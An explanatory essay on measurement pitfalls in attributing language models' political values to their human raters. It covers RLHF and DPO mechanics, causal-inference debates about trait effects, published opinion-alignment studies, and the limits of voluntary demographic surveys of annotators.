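# Measurement pitfalls in attributing a model's values to the demographics of its annotators

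## How raters' judgements reach a language model

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting, one fragment at a time, what is likely to come next. Before a company releases one as a chatbot, it usually pays people to write sample answers or choose the better of two answers, then trains the model further on the results. These raters, whom many papers call annotators or labellers, come from particular countries and age groups and have their own politics. So when a model leans one way on political or moral questions, a common explanation is that the raters leaned that way first.

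Organisations with different politics have linked bias in language models to the people who rate their responses. The America First Policy Institute, a conservative US think tank, says in its brief *AI Transparency* that AI companies subcontract feedback work to firms that employ "foreign labor (such as Nigerians) and college students", whose biases become "permanently encoded" in the models. Innovating for the Public Good had the opposite worry, that the web text open to AI companies skews conservative, but in *New Research Shows AI Systems That Shape Public Discourse Face Growing Risk* (2026) it also listed "the demographics of contractors who rate model responses" as a source of bias. In *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, Brookings recommended a rater pool with more varied politics, geography and demographics to reduce partisan skew, which assumes that the pool's make-up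 matters. All three make the point in only a sentence or two. The idea goes back at least to 2023, when Stanford HAI, in *Assessing Political Bias in Language Models*, reported hired annotators as one possible reason why models' opinions differ from the public's.

*Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, an article in The Decoder, described a Washington Post test from June 2026 in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers to political questions. The figure was 70% for DeepSeek's V4 Pro, 43% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and 7% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which presented both sides the rest of the time. Any explanation based on raters has to account for these differences between models as well as their shared leftward lean.

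### Pretraining and example answers

Training begins with pretraining, in which the developer trains the model, without raters, to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of web pages, books and other writing. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on these methods, gives an example of a pretrained model's output. When prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was", Meta's Llama 3.1 405B named George W. Bush and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and some calendar facts. A model at this stage is called a base model, though the term more generally means the model as it stands before whichever training stage is under study. The pretrained model is bad at answering questions, but there is evidence that it already has values of its own.

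The next stage, instruction tuning, teaches the question-and-answer format. People write good answers to sample prompts, and the developer trains the model to predict the answers but usually not the prompts, so that it learns to answer questions rather than ask them. The writers' opinions can enter the model at this stage even though nobody compares answers. Their influence seems to have shrunk. According to Lambert, a dataset of about 10,000 human-written examples could be state of the art soon after ChatGPT came out at the end of 2022. Tülu 3, an open model that the Allen Institute for AI released in 2024, used about a million examples, most of them written by other models.

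### From a choice between two answers to a reward

Most claims about raters concern the next stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides it into four steps. First, raters rank possible answers by some criterion, such as harmfulness. Second, the developer combines the rankings where several people judged the same answers. Third, the developer uses the results to train a reward model, which scores answers. Fourth, the developer uses those scores to train the language model further.

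A rater sees an item, which is a prompt with one or more candidate answers, usually two. The developer and the labelling firm agree beforehand on written instructions, which are often intricate and cover many corner cases. A rater may mark how strongly they prefer one answer (some early work at Anthropic used an eight-point scale), but developers commonly reduce this to a win or loss before training. The result is a preference label, a record that a rater judged one answer to a prompt better than another.

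The reward model is usually a language model itself, altered so that it puts out a single number for each answer. To get from choices to numbers, developers rely on a formula from statistics, the Bradley-Terry model. If answers A and B have rewards r_A and r_B, the chance that a rater prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The probability depends only on the gap between the two rewards, so adding ten to both changes nothing. Equal rewards give each answer a 50% chance of being chosen. A gap of 1 gives the higher-reward answer a probability of 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about 73%, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. During training, the developer adjusts the reward model to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible. This is done by minimising a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula assigned to the winning answer. If the current gap is 1 in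 favour of A, the loss is 0.31 for a label choosing A and 1.31 for a label choosing B, so the more surprising label changes the model more.

The formula has no term for who made each choice. In an invented example, 90% of group X prefer answer A to answer B, while group Y splits evenly. A pool with equal numbers from each group prefers A 70% of the time, and the gap that fits best is the natural logarithm of 70/30, or 0.85. If four-fifths of the pool comes from X, the share rises to 82% and the gap nearly doubles to 1.52, even though nobody's preference has changed. The claim about demographics rests on this arithmetic, which is sound if many people judge the same pair and the reward model can fit that pair exactly. A real reward model has to fit many items at once, and it generalises from whatever features the winning answers share.

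### From a reward to an answer

In the last step of RLHF the language model writes answers to a stock of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the high-scoring kind more probable. Without a brake, this tends to drift towards answers that exploit flaws in the reward model, so developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. Lambert derives what the ideal result looks like:

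new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(reward / β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. How much this setting matters is easy to underrate. Say the starting model has only two answers to a prompt, writes A 1% of the time and B 99%, and the reward model puts A ahead by 1. With β at 0.5 the odds of A rise about sevenfold, which still leaves A at only 7%. With β at 0.1 they rise about 22,000-fold and A takes over almost completely. The same raters and the same reward model can leave a faint trace or bring about a reversal, depending on a number that no rater ever sees.

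Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced in 2023, trains the language model directly on the labels, without a reward model. Its inventors solved the equation above for the reward, which equals β times the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's new and old probabilities, plus a term that cancels when answers are compared. Substituting this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula gives a training objective that widens the margin between chosen and rejected answers. The labels matter as much as before, but there is no separate reward model to inspect for bias. DPO also often makes both answers less probable, the rejected one by more. Some researchers suspect that the lost probability goes to answers outside the training data, which no rater judged.

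Developers train most current models further, over many rounds. They use a growing share of their computing power for reinforcement learning in areas such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer without relying on anyone's preferences.

### Who rates today

The raters of a large model are unlikely to come from a single population. The Communications Workers of America, a trade union, surveyed 160 US data workers who work for big technology companies through contractors for *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. Median pay was $15 an hour, and 87% said they regularly got tasks for which they had no adequate training. The survey covers data work in general, including rating search results, so not every respondent will have compared chatbot answers. At the high-paid end of the market, Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes platforms such as Mercor, Surge and Outlier, which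 place programmers, lawyers, investment bankers and journalists with companies like OpenAI and Meta at rates that can reach $150 an hour or more. Anthropic also works through data platforms, and the system card it published with Claude Opus 4.8 lists the workers' tasks as "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". Companies rarely publish how the work on a given model divides among such groups.

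Users also rate responses. OpenAI has at times shown ChatGPT users two answers and asked which they preferred, and many chatbots have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Some companies train on these ratings, and others use them only to compare models.

Increasingly, though, the rater is another model. This is usually called AI feedback, and the main reason for it is price. Lambert estimates that, as of 2026, a human preference label costs about $1 or more, sometimes above $10 per prompt, while a label from a model costs less than a cent. In the best-known version, Anthropic's constitutional AI, a model receives a written principle and two answers and picks the answer that fits the principle better. Anthropic has since extended its list of principles into a long statement of intended character. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) says that this statement plays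 a crucial role in training, and Anthropic says the later training of Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, aimed at the values in it. Where a model did the labelling, the demographics of hired raters can matter only indirectly, through whatever human labels went into the judging model, and the people who wrote the principles may matter more.

Lambert reports that companies still regard human labels as a competitive advantage, and that some of the better results come from sending the hard items to people and the rest to a model. His rule of thumb is that human preference data are noisy but have little systematic bias, while model-made data are consistent but biased. He is describing data quality in general, not reporting a finding about politics, but his rule gives some reason to doubt the assumption that a model's political lean comes from its human raters.

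### Four links

The claim that annotators' demographics shape a model's values depends on four steps. A rater's identity has to shape that rater's judgements, the judgements have to shape the labels, the labels have to shape the reward (explicit in RLHF, implicit in DPO), and the reward has to shape the behaviour that the public sees. Any one step can fail while the other three hold, so evidence for one provides little evidence for the rest. For instance, a survey in which two groups rate the same answers differently is evidence about only the first step.

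That first link can fail because raters work under instructions. Coyne separates three roles a developer might want raters to play: extending the designers' own judgement to new cases, supplying evidence (about facts, or about what a community thinks), and deciding with some authority of their own, as representatives of the public. In the first role, a rater should answer as the designers would, and a developer can enforce this by testing raters against its own answer key. A religious conservative who faithfully applies a permissive content policy then produces the same labels as a secular colleague. When raters represent the public or stand in for community opinion, the developer wants their own views. Developers seldom state which role they intend, and Lambert lists as an open question whether professional raters follow the preferences they are given or their own.

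Developers process raters' judgements into labels, and this can underrepresent minority views. If five raters drawn at random judge each item and the majority decides, a view held by 20% of the pool determines only about 6% of the labels, and one held by 40% determines about 32%. Developers also discard data, particularly from the first weeks of a contract, when the instructions are still changing.

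The reward model may learn something other than what divided the raters. Length and formatting are common examples. If the winning answers tend to be longer, the reward model may learn to favour long answers, whatever the raters' reasons for choosing them. It can also acquire a lean that the labels do not obviously contain. *Some language reward models exhibit political bias*, from MIT News, reported that reward models leaned left even after training on factual data, where the right label should not depend on anyone's politics.

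At the last link, a strong penalty can keep the language model close to its starting point, and later training can overwrite what the raters taught it. Behaviour can also change for reasons outside the chain. Brookings recounts that in July 2025 Elon Musk objected when Grok, his company's chatbot, named misinformation and disinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilisation. The next day he released a new version, which named low birth rates instead. That was probably too soon for the change to have come from recruiting different raters. The America First Policy Institute itself lists two sources of lean besides feedback work: the text used in pretraining, and system prompts, the hidden instructions that a developer places ahead of a user's conversation.

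## What it means to say that raters' demographics caused a model's values

The four links above are a route by which raters could shape a model. People who say that raters did shape one may mean any of four things:

1. Resemblance: the model's answers are closer to one group's opinions than to another's.
2. Label difference: raters from one group label items differently from raters in another group.
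3. Pool effect: the model would have different values if another group had labelled the same items under the same instructions.
4. Trait effect: some of that difference is due to the demographic trait itself, and not to things that go with it, such as education or country.

A researcher can observe a resemblance by surveying a model, or a label difference by comparing two sets of labels. Pool effects and trait effects are causal, so they involve a comparison with another model, which in most cases nobody has trained. The America First Policy Institute's complaint about Nigerian raters is true only if there is at least a pool effect. If the complaint is about Nigerians as such, and not about whoever does the work at that wage, there must also be a trait effect.

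### The pool effect as a subtraction

The pool effect is

V(pool A, items, instructions, base model) − V(pool B, the same items, instructions and base model)

where V is the trained model's score on some stated test of its values. Training runs that differ only in their random numbers produce slightly different models, so V is best read as an average over several runs.

Suppose a model is scored by how many of 100 contested questions it gives the left-leaning answer to. The base model scores 58. It scores 66 after training on labels from raters under 30, and 63 after training on labels from raters over 60. The pool effect is the difference between the two trained models, which is 3 points. If the model trained on the younger raters' labels is released, an outsider who compares it only with the base model would see a rise of 8 points and might attribute all of it to the young raters. But 5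 of the 8 points appear with either pool, so they must come from something the two training runs share, such as the items, the instructions, the training method or opinions common to both age groups.

The effect of young raters can only be defined relative to some other pool of raters. It also depends on the items, the instructions and the base model. Replacing one pool with the other may have no effect if every item is a programming question or the instructions dictate the answer. Holding the items fixed also excludes one way raters might affect the model. When a developer collects labels in rounds, the answers in the second round may come from a model that has already learned from the first, so the two pools would end up rating different answers. To include this effect, a researcher has to fix the prompts, let the answers vary and report that choice.

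Outsiders can observe a released model but not the one that a different pool of raters would have produced. With human subjects, this obstacle is permanent, because a patient who took a drug cannot also have gone without it. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. But anyone who has the base model can copy it and train one copy on each pool's labels. The remaining difficulties are the cost of training and variation between runs.

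### Whether a trait can be a cause

Suppose the researcher in the example recruits a third pool, over 60 but with as many graduates as the young pool, and the resulting model scores 65. Two of the 3 points seem to be associated with education, which leaves 1 for age. It is debatable whether that 1 point is the trait effect. If the older raters have fewer degrees because universities had fewer places when they were young, their schooling is partly a result of when they were born, and adjusting for it removes part of the effect of their age.

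Some statisticians doubt that it is meaningful to speak of the effect of a trait such as race or sex. Kohler-Hausmann's *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (2019) describes this dispute as it concerns race. In the standard statistical framework, the effect of a treatment is the difference between a unit's outcome with the treatment and the same unit's outcome without it. Paul Holland argued in 1986 that only things that could in principle be treatments in an experiment can be causes, which he and Donald Rubin put as "no causation without manipulation". Nobody can give a person another race or sex and still have the same person, so on this view, saying that a rater chose an answer because she is a woman reports only an association between sex and choices.

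The pool effect satisfies Holland's rule, because the unit is a copy of the base model, the treatment is a batch of labels, and a developer can decide whom to hire. Resemblance and label difference are associations rather than effects, so the rule calls only the trait effect into question. The economist James Heckman, whom Kohler-Hausmann quotes, replied that Holland had confused a practical problem with a theoretical one, because a researcher can define an effect that no data could identify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes a related complaint, that theories of this kind tie causation too closely to what humans happen to be able to manipulate.

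*Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics* (Greiner and Rubin, 2011) looked for a way around the rule by moving from actual traits to perceived ones. The unit is a decision-maker, such as an employer, and the treatment is the race the employer perceives, which an experimenter can vary by sending out otherwise identical applications with different signs of the applicant's race. Greiner's *Timing Is Everything* places the natural moment of treatment at the point when the decision-maker first perceives the trait. Researchers can safely adjust for facts settled before that moment, but later facts may be results of the perception. Kohler-Hausmann describes a court case in which an expert analysed 20,059 traffic-stop forms. The judge faulted him for omitting factors such as the driver's manner towards the police, but on Greiner and Rubin's account the officer's treatment of the driver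 may already have affected that manner.

Greiner and Rubin's approach fits cases where someone perceives the rater. For instance, a reviewer might reject more labels from accounts registered in Kenya, and a study that adjusted for the reviewer's own quality scores would hide this. Such rejections could contribute to a pool effect. But the usual claim about demographics is that raters' backgrounds shape their own judgement, which doesn't depend on how anyone perceives them, so the approach answers a different question from most of what the trait effect covers.

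Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, propose splitting the trait into components. Wasow (2015), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks' featured on Vox*, quotes a list of them: skin colour, neighbourhood, language and socioeconomic status. Sen and Wasow recommend either measuring how people respond to a racial cue or comparing members of one group who differ in a component that someone can change. The second design suits raters better. A researcher could hire only Nigerian raters, give a random half of them a briefing on American politics, and see whether their labels move towards those of American raters. If they do, part of the apparent effect of nationality was unfamiliarity with American politics. The claim about the trait's effect then becomes several smaller claims, some of them testable. Pepinsky (2014), in *When Your Epistemology Won't Cooperate with Reality*, endorsed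 the approach with the reservation that the researcher manipulates the conditions under which people encounter race, which seems different from manipulating race.

Kohler-Hausmann's own objection would stand even if manipulation were easy. She argues that race in the United States shapes medical care before birth, where people live, how they are schooled and how others treat them, so there is no otherwise identical person of another race to compare with. She compares this to asking how ridership on the Washington Metro would have differed if Hillary Clinton had been inaugurated in 2017 instead of Donald Trump. Turnout and much else would have had to be different beforehand, so the inauguration could not have changed alone. A later article, *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, extends the objection to perceived traits, on the ground that perceiving someone's race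 is often inseparable from perceiving other relevant things about them.

Much of her argument about discrimination concerns which treatment of people is unjust, which has no obvious counterpart in a study of labels. The sociological part does apply to such studies. It counts against any study that matches raters on education and income and then calls the remaining difference the effect of race. The pool effect avoids this objection because replacing one pool with another replaces whole people, including their histories.

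The pool effect is probably the right quantity for a developer deciding whom to hire, since every rater brings the whole bundle of traits. Trait effects matter more for prediction. If young American raters shift a model by 3 points, whether young Indian raters would do the same depends on which traits in the bundle caused the shift.

### Santurkar and the liberal match

Much of the published evidence is about how closely models' answers resemble those of demographic groups. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research opinion polls to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. For each question, they compared the probabilities the model assigned to the possible answers, excluding refusals, with the answers of 60 demographic groups in the United States.

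They measure closeness with the Wasserstein distance. Turning one distribution into the other means moving probability along the answer scale, and the distance is the smallest possible total of probability moved times steps moved. With N possible answers, the score for a question is 1 − distance / (N − 1), and the overall score is the average over questions. Suppose a group divides 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% over four answers running from "a great deal" to "not at all". A model that always gives the group's most common answer is at a distance of 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.0 and scores 0.67. A model with no leaning, which gives each answer a 25% chance, is at a distance of 0.5 and scores higher, at 0.83.

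That oddity helps in reading the results. These are the scores by political ideology for an OpenAI base model, an OpenAI model tuned on human feedback, and AI21's tuned model:

| Group | davinci (base) | text-davinci-003 (tuned) | j1-grande-v2-beta (tuned) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | 0.778 |
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 | 0.780 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | 0.804 |
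| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | 0.788 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 | 0.782 |

Davinci's scores for matching the opinions of liberals and of the very conservative differ by 0.002. For text-davinci-003 the gap is 0.060, and Santurkar and colleagues found that OpenAI's tuned models also matched wealthier and better-educated people best. Much of the talk of a shift towards liberals comes from these results. The ranking did change in liberals' favour, but text-davinci-003 scores lower than davinci with every group in the table, including liberals. It typically put more than 99% of its probability on one answer, which lowers its score with any group whose members disagree among themselves. AI21's tuned model still matched moderates best and behaved much like the base models, so tuning on human feedback does not always produce a ranking that favours liberals.

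The groups closest in opinion to OpenAI's tuned models resembled the crowdworkers described in OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF. Those crowdworkers were mostly young, white or Southeast Asian, and college-educated. In a footnote, Santurkar and colleagues declined to conclude that the models got their opinions from their raters, because OpenAI had not made public who rated for its production systems.

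A published list of raters would not have settled whether their demographics caused the models' values. The models were compared with Americans who answered Pew's polls, not with the crowdworkers themselves, and a young graduate in Manila may not agree with one in Boston. Americans aged 65 or over matched all nine models poorly, including base models that had never been trained on human feedback. InstructGPT had almost no crowdworkers in that age group, but this shortage cannot explain the poor match with the base models. Text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 also sided with conservatives on religion, which one would not expect from a pool of liberal raters.

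These models are several generations old, so the study's findings about chatbots are now mainly of historical interest. Later work still uses its method.

### Reward models and content moderators

The reward model is a natural place to look for any influence of raters' opinions, since it learns directly from their labels. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Yang (2025) used seven open reward models from five teams to score the possible answers to 493 of the same survey questions. Yang converted each model's scores into probabilities, with higher probabilities for higher-scoring answers, and compared these with the 60 groups' answers.

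The reward models were closest to people from the American South with less formal education. This is far from the 2023 result, which pointed to educated liberals, and is hard to reconcile with a simple account in which models resemble young graduates. The overall level of agreement depended mostly on which reward model Yang tested. On a second dataset, of people's conversations with chatbots, agreement with all respondents together ranged from 0.73 to 0.93 across models. The ranking of the groups varied less, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 between models (1 would mean identical rankings). The correlation was 0.91 for income groups and 0.83 for political parties, but 0.42 for education and 0.3 for ethnicity, so the finding about education is one of the less reliable ones.

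Agreement between teams suggests a common source, but Yang's study cannot show what it is. Yang trained no models, used one question format for the main results and collected most of the data in the third quarter of 2024. A resemblance in the reward model also may not carry over to the language model the public uses. Yang argues that reward models with the same preference rankings would produce the same language model, but under the RLHF formula in the previous section, the language model also depends on the size of the gaps between rewards.

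In *The Ghost Annotator*, Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026) compared models with individual annotators. They had four small models, two from Meta's Llama family and two from Alibaba's Qwen family, rate online comments from four existing datasets for offensiveness, hate speech, violence or acceptability. They scored how badly each human label fitted the model's prediction, and summarised each annotator by the three quartiles of these scores. They summarised the model the same way, but used only the items on which it gave a rating that no human had given. Then they took the quarter of annotators most similar to the model and counted how many came from each of ten groups. If group made no difference, about 25% of each group would be in that quarter.

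When Lai and colleagues built the model's profile from the three datasets that these annotators had not worked on, about 21% to 22% of men aged 18 to 30 from sub-Saharan Africa were in the quarter nearest to it, compared with 28% to 29% of women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania. The pattern held for all four models. The researchers suspect that the cause is pretraining text that under-represents African views. Because the sub-Saharan men were the largest group of annotators, with 169 people, the researchers conclude that adding annotators from a group is not enough to bring models closer to it.

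That conclusion does not follow, because Lai and colleagues did not train any of the models on these annotators' labels. The size of a group in a comparison dataset has no bearing on what would happen if a developer trained on more labels from that group. The consistency across models is also weaker evidence than it looks. On one of the outside datasets, a Llama model and a Qwen model have identical shares, to four decimal places, in all ten groups. Two models from different companies may really be that alike, or three numbers may be too few to tell models apart, and the ranking may mostly reflect differences among the annotators. When the profile came from the dataset that the annotators themselves had rated, the share for the young sub-Saharan men ranged from 13% to 27% depending on the model. In a group of 169, chance alone can easily move a share 3 points from 25%. Lai and colleagues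 did find that the similarity scores differed from randomised ones, so there may be a real pattern, but it is small.

### Other ways to get a match

When a model is compared with 60 groups, one of them has to be the closest match. Because traits are correlated, a model that matches liberals for any reason will also tend to match other groups that include many liberals.

The scoring can also make a model seem to share a group's opinions when only the spread of their answers is similar. A model that gives all four answers equal probability scores 0.83 with the group that divided 40/30/20/10, but 0.63 with a group that divides 70/20/10/0. Santurkar's base models and Yang's reward models both came out relatively close to people with incomes under $30,000. If poorer respondents' answers are more spread out, this could account for some of that closeness. This is easy to check by scoring an imaginary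 model that answers at random and seeing which groups it resembles.

A model can also seem to represent a country well, whoever its raters were, because both the model and the country's people give answers near the middle of the scale. In *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025), models answering on behalf of different countries gave similar answers, near the middle of almost every scale. The study's preferred measure therefore allows for the models' drift towards a global average.

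A model's values can also have causes unrelated to the raters' identities. The pretraining text or the company's instructions may already express the same opinions. Or the developer may have recruited graduates for their fluent English and separately filtered the pretraining data for educated prose. The raters and the model would then resemble each other because both reflect the developer's preferences, without the raters' demographics having caused the model's values.

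A pool of raters can change a model without making it more like them. If conservative raters prefer short, blunt answers, a reward model may learn to favour bluntness, and a blunt model might more openly state whatever leaning it got from pretraining. If that leaning is liberal, the raters could move the model's stated opinions away from their own. So the match between a model's opinions and its raters' opinions, whether good or poor, is weak evidence of whether the raters affected the model.

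### Error in measuring the values

This all assumes that V can be measured. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested that assumption on five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They took 180 survey questions that people in 15 countries had answered and changed only the presentation, listing the answers in ascending or descending order and asking for either the number of an answer or its text. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation between the countries' human answers was 0.114. Changes in format often shifted the models' answers by more than that, so reversing the list could shift a model's answers by more than the typical difference between countries.

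Less direct tests had the same problem. Khan and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite job applicants' cover letters in pairs that expressed opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism, and then asked models which letters they preferred. Requiring the models to give reasons before the rating had an effect of 0.77 on the preference between long-term and short-term orientation but only 0.015 on attitudes to hierarchy, so a researcher who tested only hierarchy would have thought the measure stable.

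Mazeika and colleagues had reported that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries above lives in others. In their most telling test, Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare the same 11 countries in pairs. It ranked the countries unequally on a four-point scale with no neutral option, but chose "no preference" in every comparison on a five-point scale that allowed it. Khan and colleagues scored the answers more simply than Mazeika and colleagues had, but the contrast between the two scales does not depend on that difference. Which scale shows the model's values depends partly on how "values" is defined, so anyone making a claim about raters has to fix the definition before looking at the results.

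Newer models may be steadier than these, and some survey results are less fragile than others. Santurkar and colleagues repeated their analysis with other prompt templates and with the answers in a different order, and the results held. They left open whether multiple-choice answers predict what a chatbot writes in conversation.

Format errors directly bias a claim of resemblance, which compares a model with people, whenever they shift the model's answers but not the people's. A pool effect compares two models trained on different rater pools, so a shift common to both cancels out. If reversing the order of the answer options adds 0.10 to each model's score, then 0.52 and 0.48 become 0.62 and 0.58, and the effect is still 0.04. But the two models may react differently. If reversal moves the first to 0.58 and the second to 0.61, the effect goes from 0.04 to −0.03, so the raters' apparent influence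 changes direction with the order of the options. Averaging over more questions in one format will not reveal this. Researchers have to put the same questions to both models in several formats and report the pool effect for each.

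## Finding out who the raters were

Researchers usually report how many items their raters labelled, but rarely who the raters were. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) audited 2,667 labelling tasks from 1,603 papers published at the main natural language processing venues between 2018 and 2025. They used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to extract details from each paper about who did the labelling and how. On 72 tasks that people had also coded by hand, the model's output matched the human coders' agreed answers 79.9% of the time, about as often as two human coders matched each other.

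The papers' authors described how they had recruited their raters for 90.4% of the tasks. They reported personal traits much less often:

| Trait | Tasks reporting it | Share of all tasks | 2018–2021 | 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 1,064 | 39.9% | 22.2% | 47.0% |
| Country of residence | 371 | 13.9% | 11.9% | 14.7% |
| Gender | 165 | 6.2% | 1.0% | 8.3% |
| Age | 144 | 5.4% | 0.8% | 7.3% |
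| Nationality or country of origin | 60 | 2.2% | 0.5% | 2.9% |
| Political orientation | 15 | 0.6% | 0.1% | 0.7% |

The figures for education and residence rest on loose coding rules. The rules counted education as reported whenever a paper called its raters experts, which would account for 855 of the 1,064 tasks. They also accepted an indirect clue, such as a job at an American university, as a country of residence. The figure for politics is the hardest to check. None of the 72 hand-coded tasks reported the raters' politics, so nobody knows how reliably Gemini finds such cases. But if Gemini missed nine out of ten, the true share would still be under 6%.

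Rates across the whole field are probably lower, since Kunilovskaya and colleagues chose papers whose titles or abstracts mentioned annotation or human evaluation. Only about 13% of the tasks asked raters to compare or rank things, as preference labelling does. The audit also leaves out the private datasets behind commercial chatbots. Developers' disclosures about those datasets may not help much, because a list of tasks, like the one in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, doesn't show which countries the workers came from.

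### Voluntary surveys

The best-known figures on the raters of a commercial model come from a voluntary, anonymous survey of the labellers for OpenAI's InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Nineteen people answered it. The whole team had 40 members, according to a table in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), a study that collected feedback on language models from 1,500 people.

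OpenAI published the results as percentages, including 22% Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. These fit 18 people answering the question, of whom four were Filipino, four Bangladeshi and three American, with one each from seven other countries. None was Nigerian. Santurkar and colleagues relied on these few answers when they noted that OpenAI's tuned models resembled the InstructGPT crowdworkers.

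Other authors tend to leave out the number of respondents when they repeat such figures. Lodoen and Orchard (2025), in *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, wrote that OpenAI's annotators "are predominantly Filipino and Bangladeshi nationals (50% of all crowd workers)" and that Anthropic's are largely white. They cite a 2024 paper by Anne Arzberger and others. The figures for OpenAI very probably come from the InstructGPT survey, since both the nationalities and the largest age group (25 to 34) match. That survey covered only one project, but the 2025 paper describes the company's annotators as a whole, in the present tense. Filipinos and Bangladeshis gave 8 of the survey's 18 answers, or 44%. They would be only 20% of the team of 40 if none of the other labellers came from those countries.

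OpenAI's own surveys describe different groups of raters. The 21 labellers who answered the survey for the earlier *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) were more likely to be white and American. The workforce has also grown much larger. Cox (2026) reports in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, citing an internal document, that OpenAI projects can include more than ten thousand contractors.

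The response rate was lower in an early Anthropic project. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) paid 324 US crowdworkers to provoke models into harmful answers. At each turn, the worker picked the more harmful of two replies, and Anthropic used these choices to train a reward model. Only 115 workers filled in the demographic survey. About 50 workers produced roughly 80% of the attacks, but because the survey was anonymous, nobody can tell how many of them were among the 115, and Ganguli and colleagues could not examine whether a worker's traits affected the attacks. An anonymous survey can describe a pool of raters without showing whether groups within it labelled differently.

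Google got more answers for LaMDA, a conversational model. According to *LaMDA* (2022), 86% of the 106 volunteers who held conversations with the model completed the survey. But Google had removed identifying details, so a volunteer who came to several sessions counts more than once. Another 20 people, all paid crowdworkers, received a slightly different survey with no non-binary option.

### What missing answers leave open

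Suppose that 19 of 40 raters answer a survey and 12 of them say they are liberal. That is 63% of those who answered. If none of the 21 silent raters is liberal, the pool's liberal share is 12/40, or 30%. If all of them are, it is 33/40, or 82.5%. Without further assumptions, the survey cannot narrow this range. In general, if a fraction r of the pool answers and a fraction p of those people have the trait, then

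r × p ≤ true share ≤ r × p + (1 − r)

The width of the range is 1 − r, the fraction who did not answer. A larger pool does not make it narrower unless the response rate rises as well. The same calculation for the share of women, counting anyone who declined to give a gender as unknown, gives these results:

| Pool | Raters | Answered | Women among those who answered | Possible share of women in the pool |
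|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 40 | 19 | 42% | 20% to 75% |
| Ganguli and colleagues | 324 | 115 | 52% | 19% to 83% |
| *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* | 1,500 | 1,500 | 48% | 48% |

A conventional margin of error would be narrower. Treating the 19 as a random draw from the 40 puts the liberal share at roughly 47% to 79%. But this assumes that raters' politics are unrelated to whether they answer. There is reason to doubt that, since a conservative who thinks the client is liberal may prefer not to answer. OpenAI seems to have anticipated a similar worry in 2020, when it told labellers that their answers would not affect hiring or firing.

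A modest difference in willingness to answer is enough to mislead. If the 40 raters are 20 liberals and 20 others, and 60% of the liberals answer but only 35% of the others, then 12 liberals and 7 others reply. Liberals make up the same 63% of the replies, even though the pool is evenly split. A researcher who assumes that neither group was more than twice as likely to answer as the other can narrow the range for the liberal share of the pool to between 46% and 77%. The assumption may be wrong, but readers can see it and argue with it.

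Some published surveys contain hints about who doesn't answer. The 19 InstructGPT respondents also answered questions about the job, and all of them said they were glad to have done it. The whole team may have been happy, or the unhappy members may have ignored the survey. People also skip some questions more than others. Among the 116 people who judged the safety of LaMDA's replies, 7% declined to give their sexual orientation and 7% their disability status, while Google's table lists no refusals for gender or age. In *STAR* (2024), another red-teaming study, 5.4% of participants preferred not to state their ethnicity.

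A blank answer can also mean that the person was never asked. Google's table for the LaMDA conversations lists 16% of participants as "No Response" on whether they were LGBTQ+. The 20 crowdworkers who took a different survey also made up 16% of participants, so they may never have seen the question.

Researchers can check whether respondents resemble the whole population if they have outside information about it. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022) surveyed people in natural language processing, and about 5% of the 6,323 eligible researchers replied. Americans made up 58% of respondents but only 35% of members of the field's main professional association, while people from Asia and the Pacific made up 8% of respondents and 26% of members. Yet the proportion of men roughly matched that at one of the association's conferences. Because a sample can match on gender and still be far off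 on country, a match on the one trait a researcher can check is weak evidence that the sample is representative in its politics. A labelling firm usually knows where it sends each worker's pay, so it could at least make this comparison for country.

### False answers

Some of the people who do answer give false information. A task open only to conservatives, for example, gives other people a financial reason to say they are conservative. Researchers can reduce this problem by asking about traits before workers know which answers qualify them for the task. Workers may also sell or lend their accounts, and the new user's labels are then recorded under the original owner's age, gender and country. Repeating the questions months later may reveal some of these changes, though a careful buyer would know what to answer.

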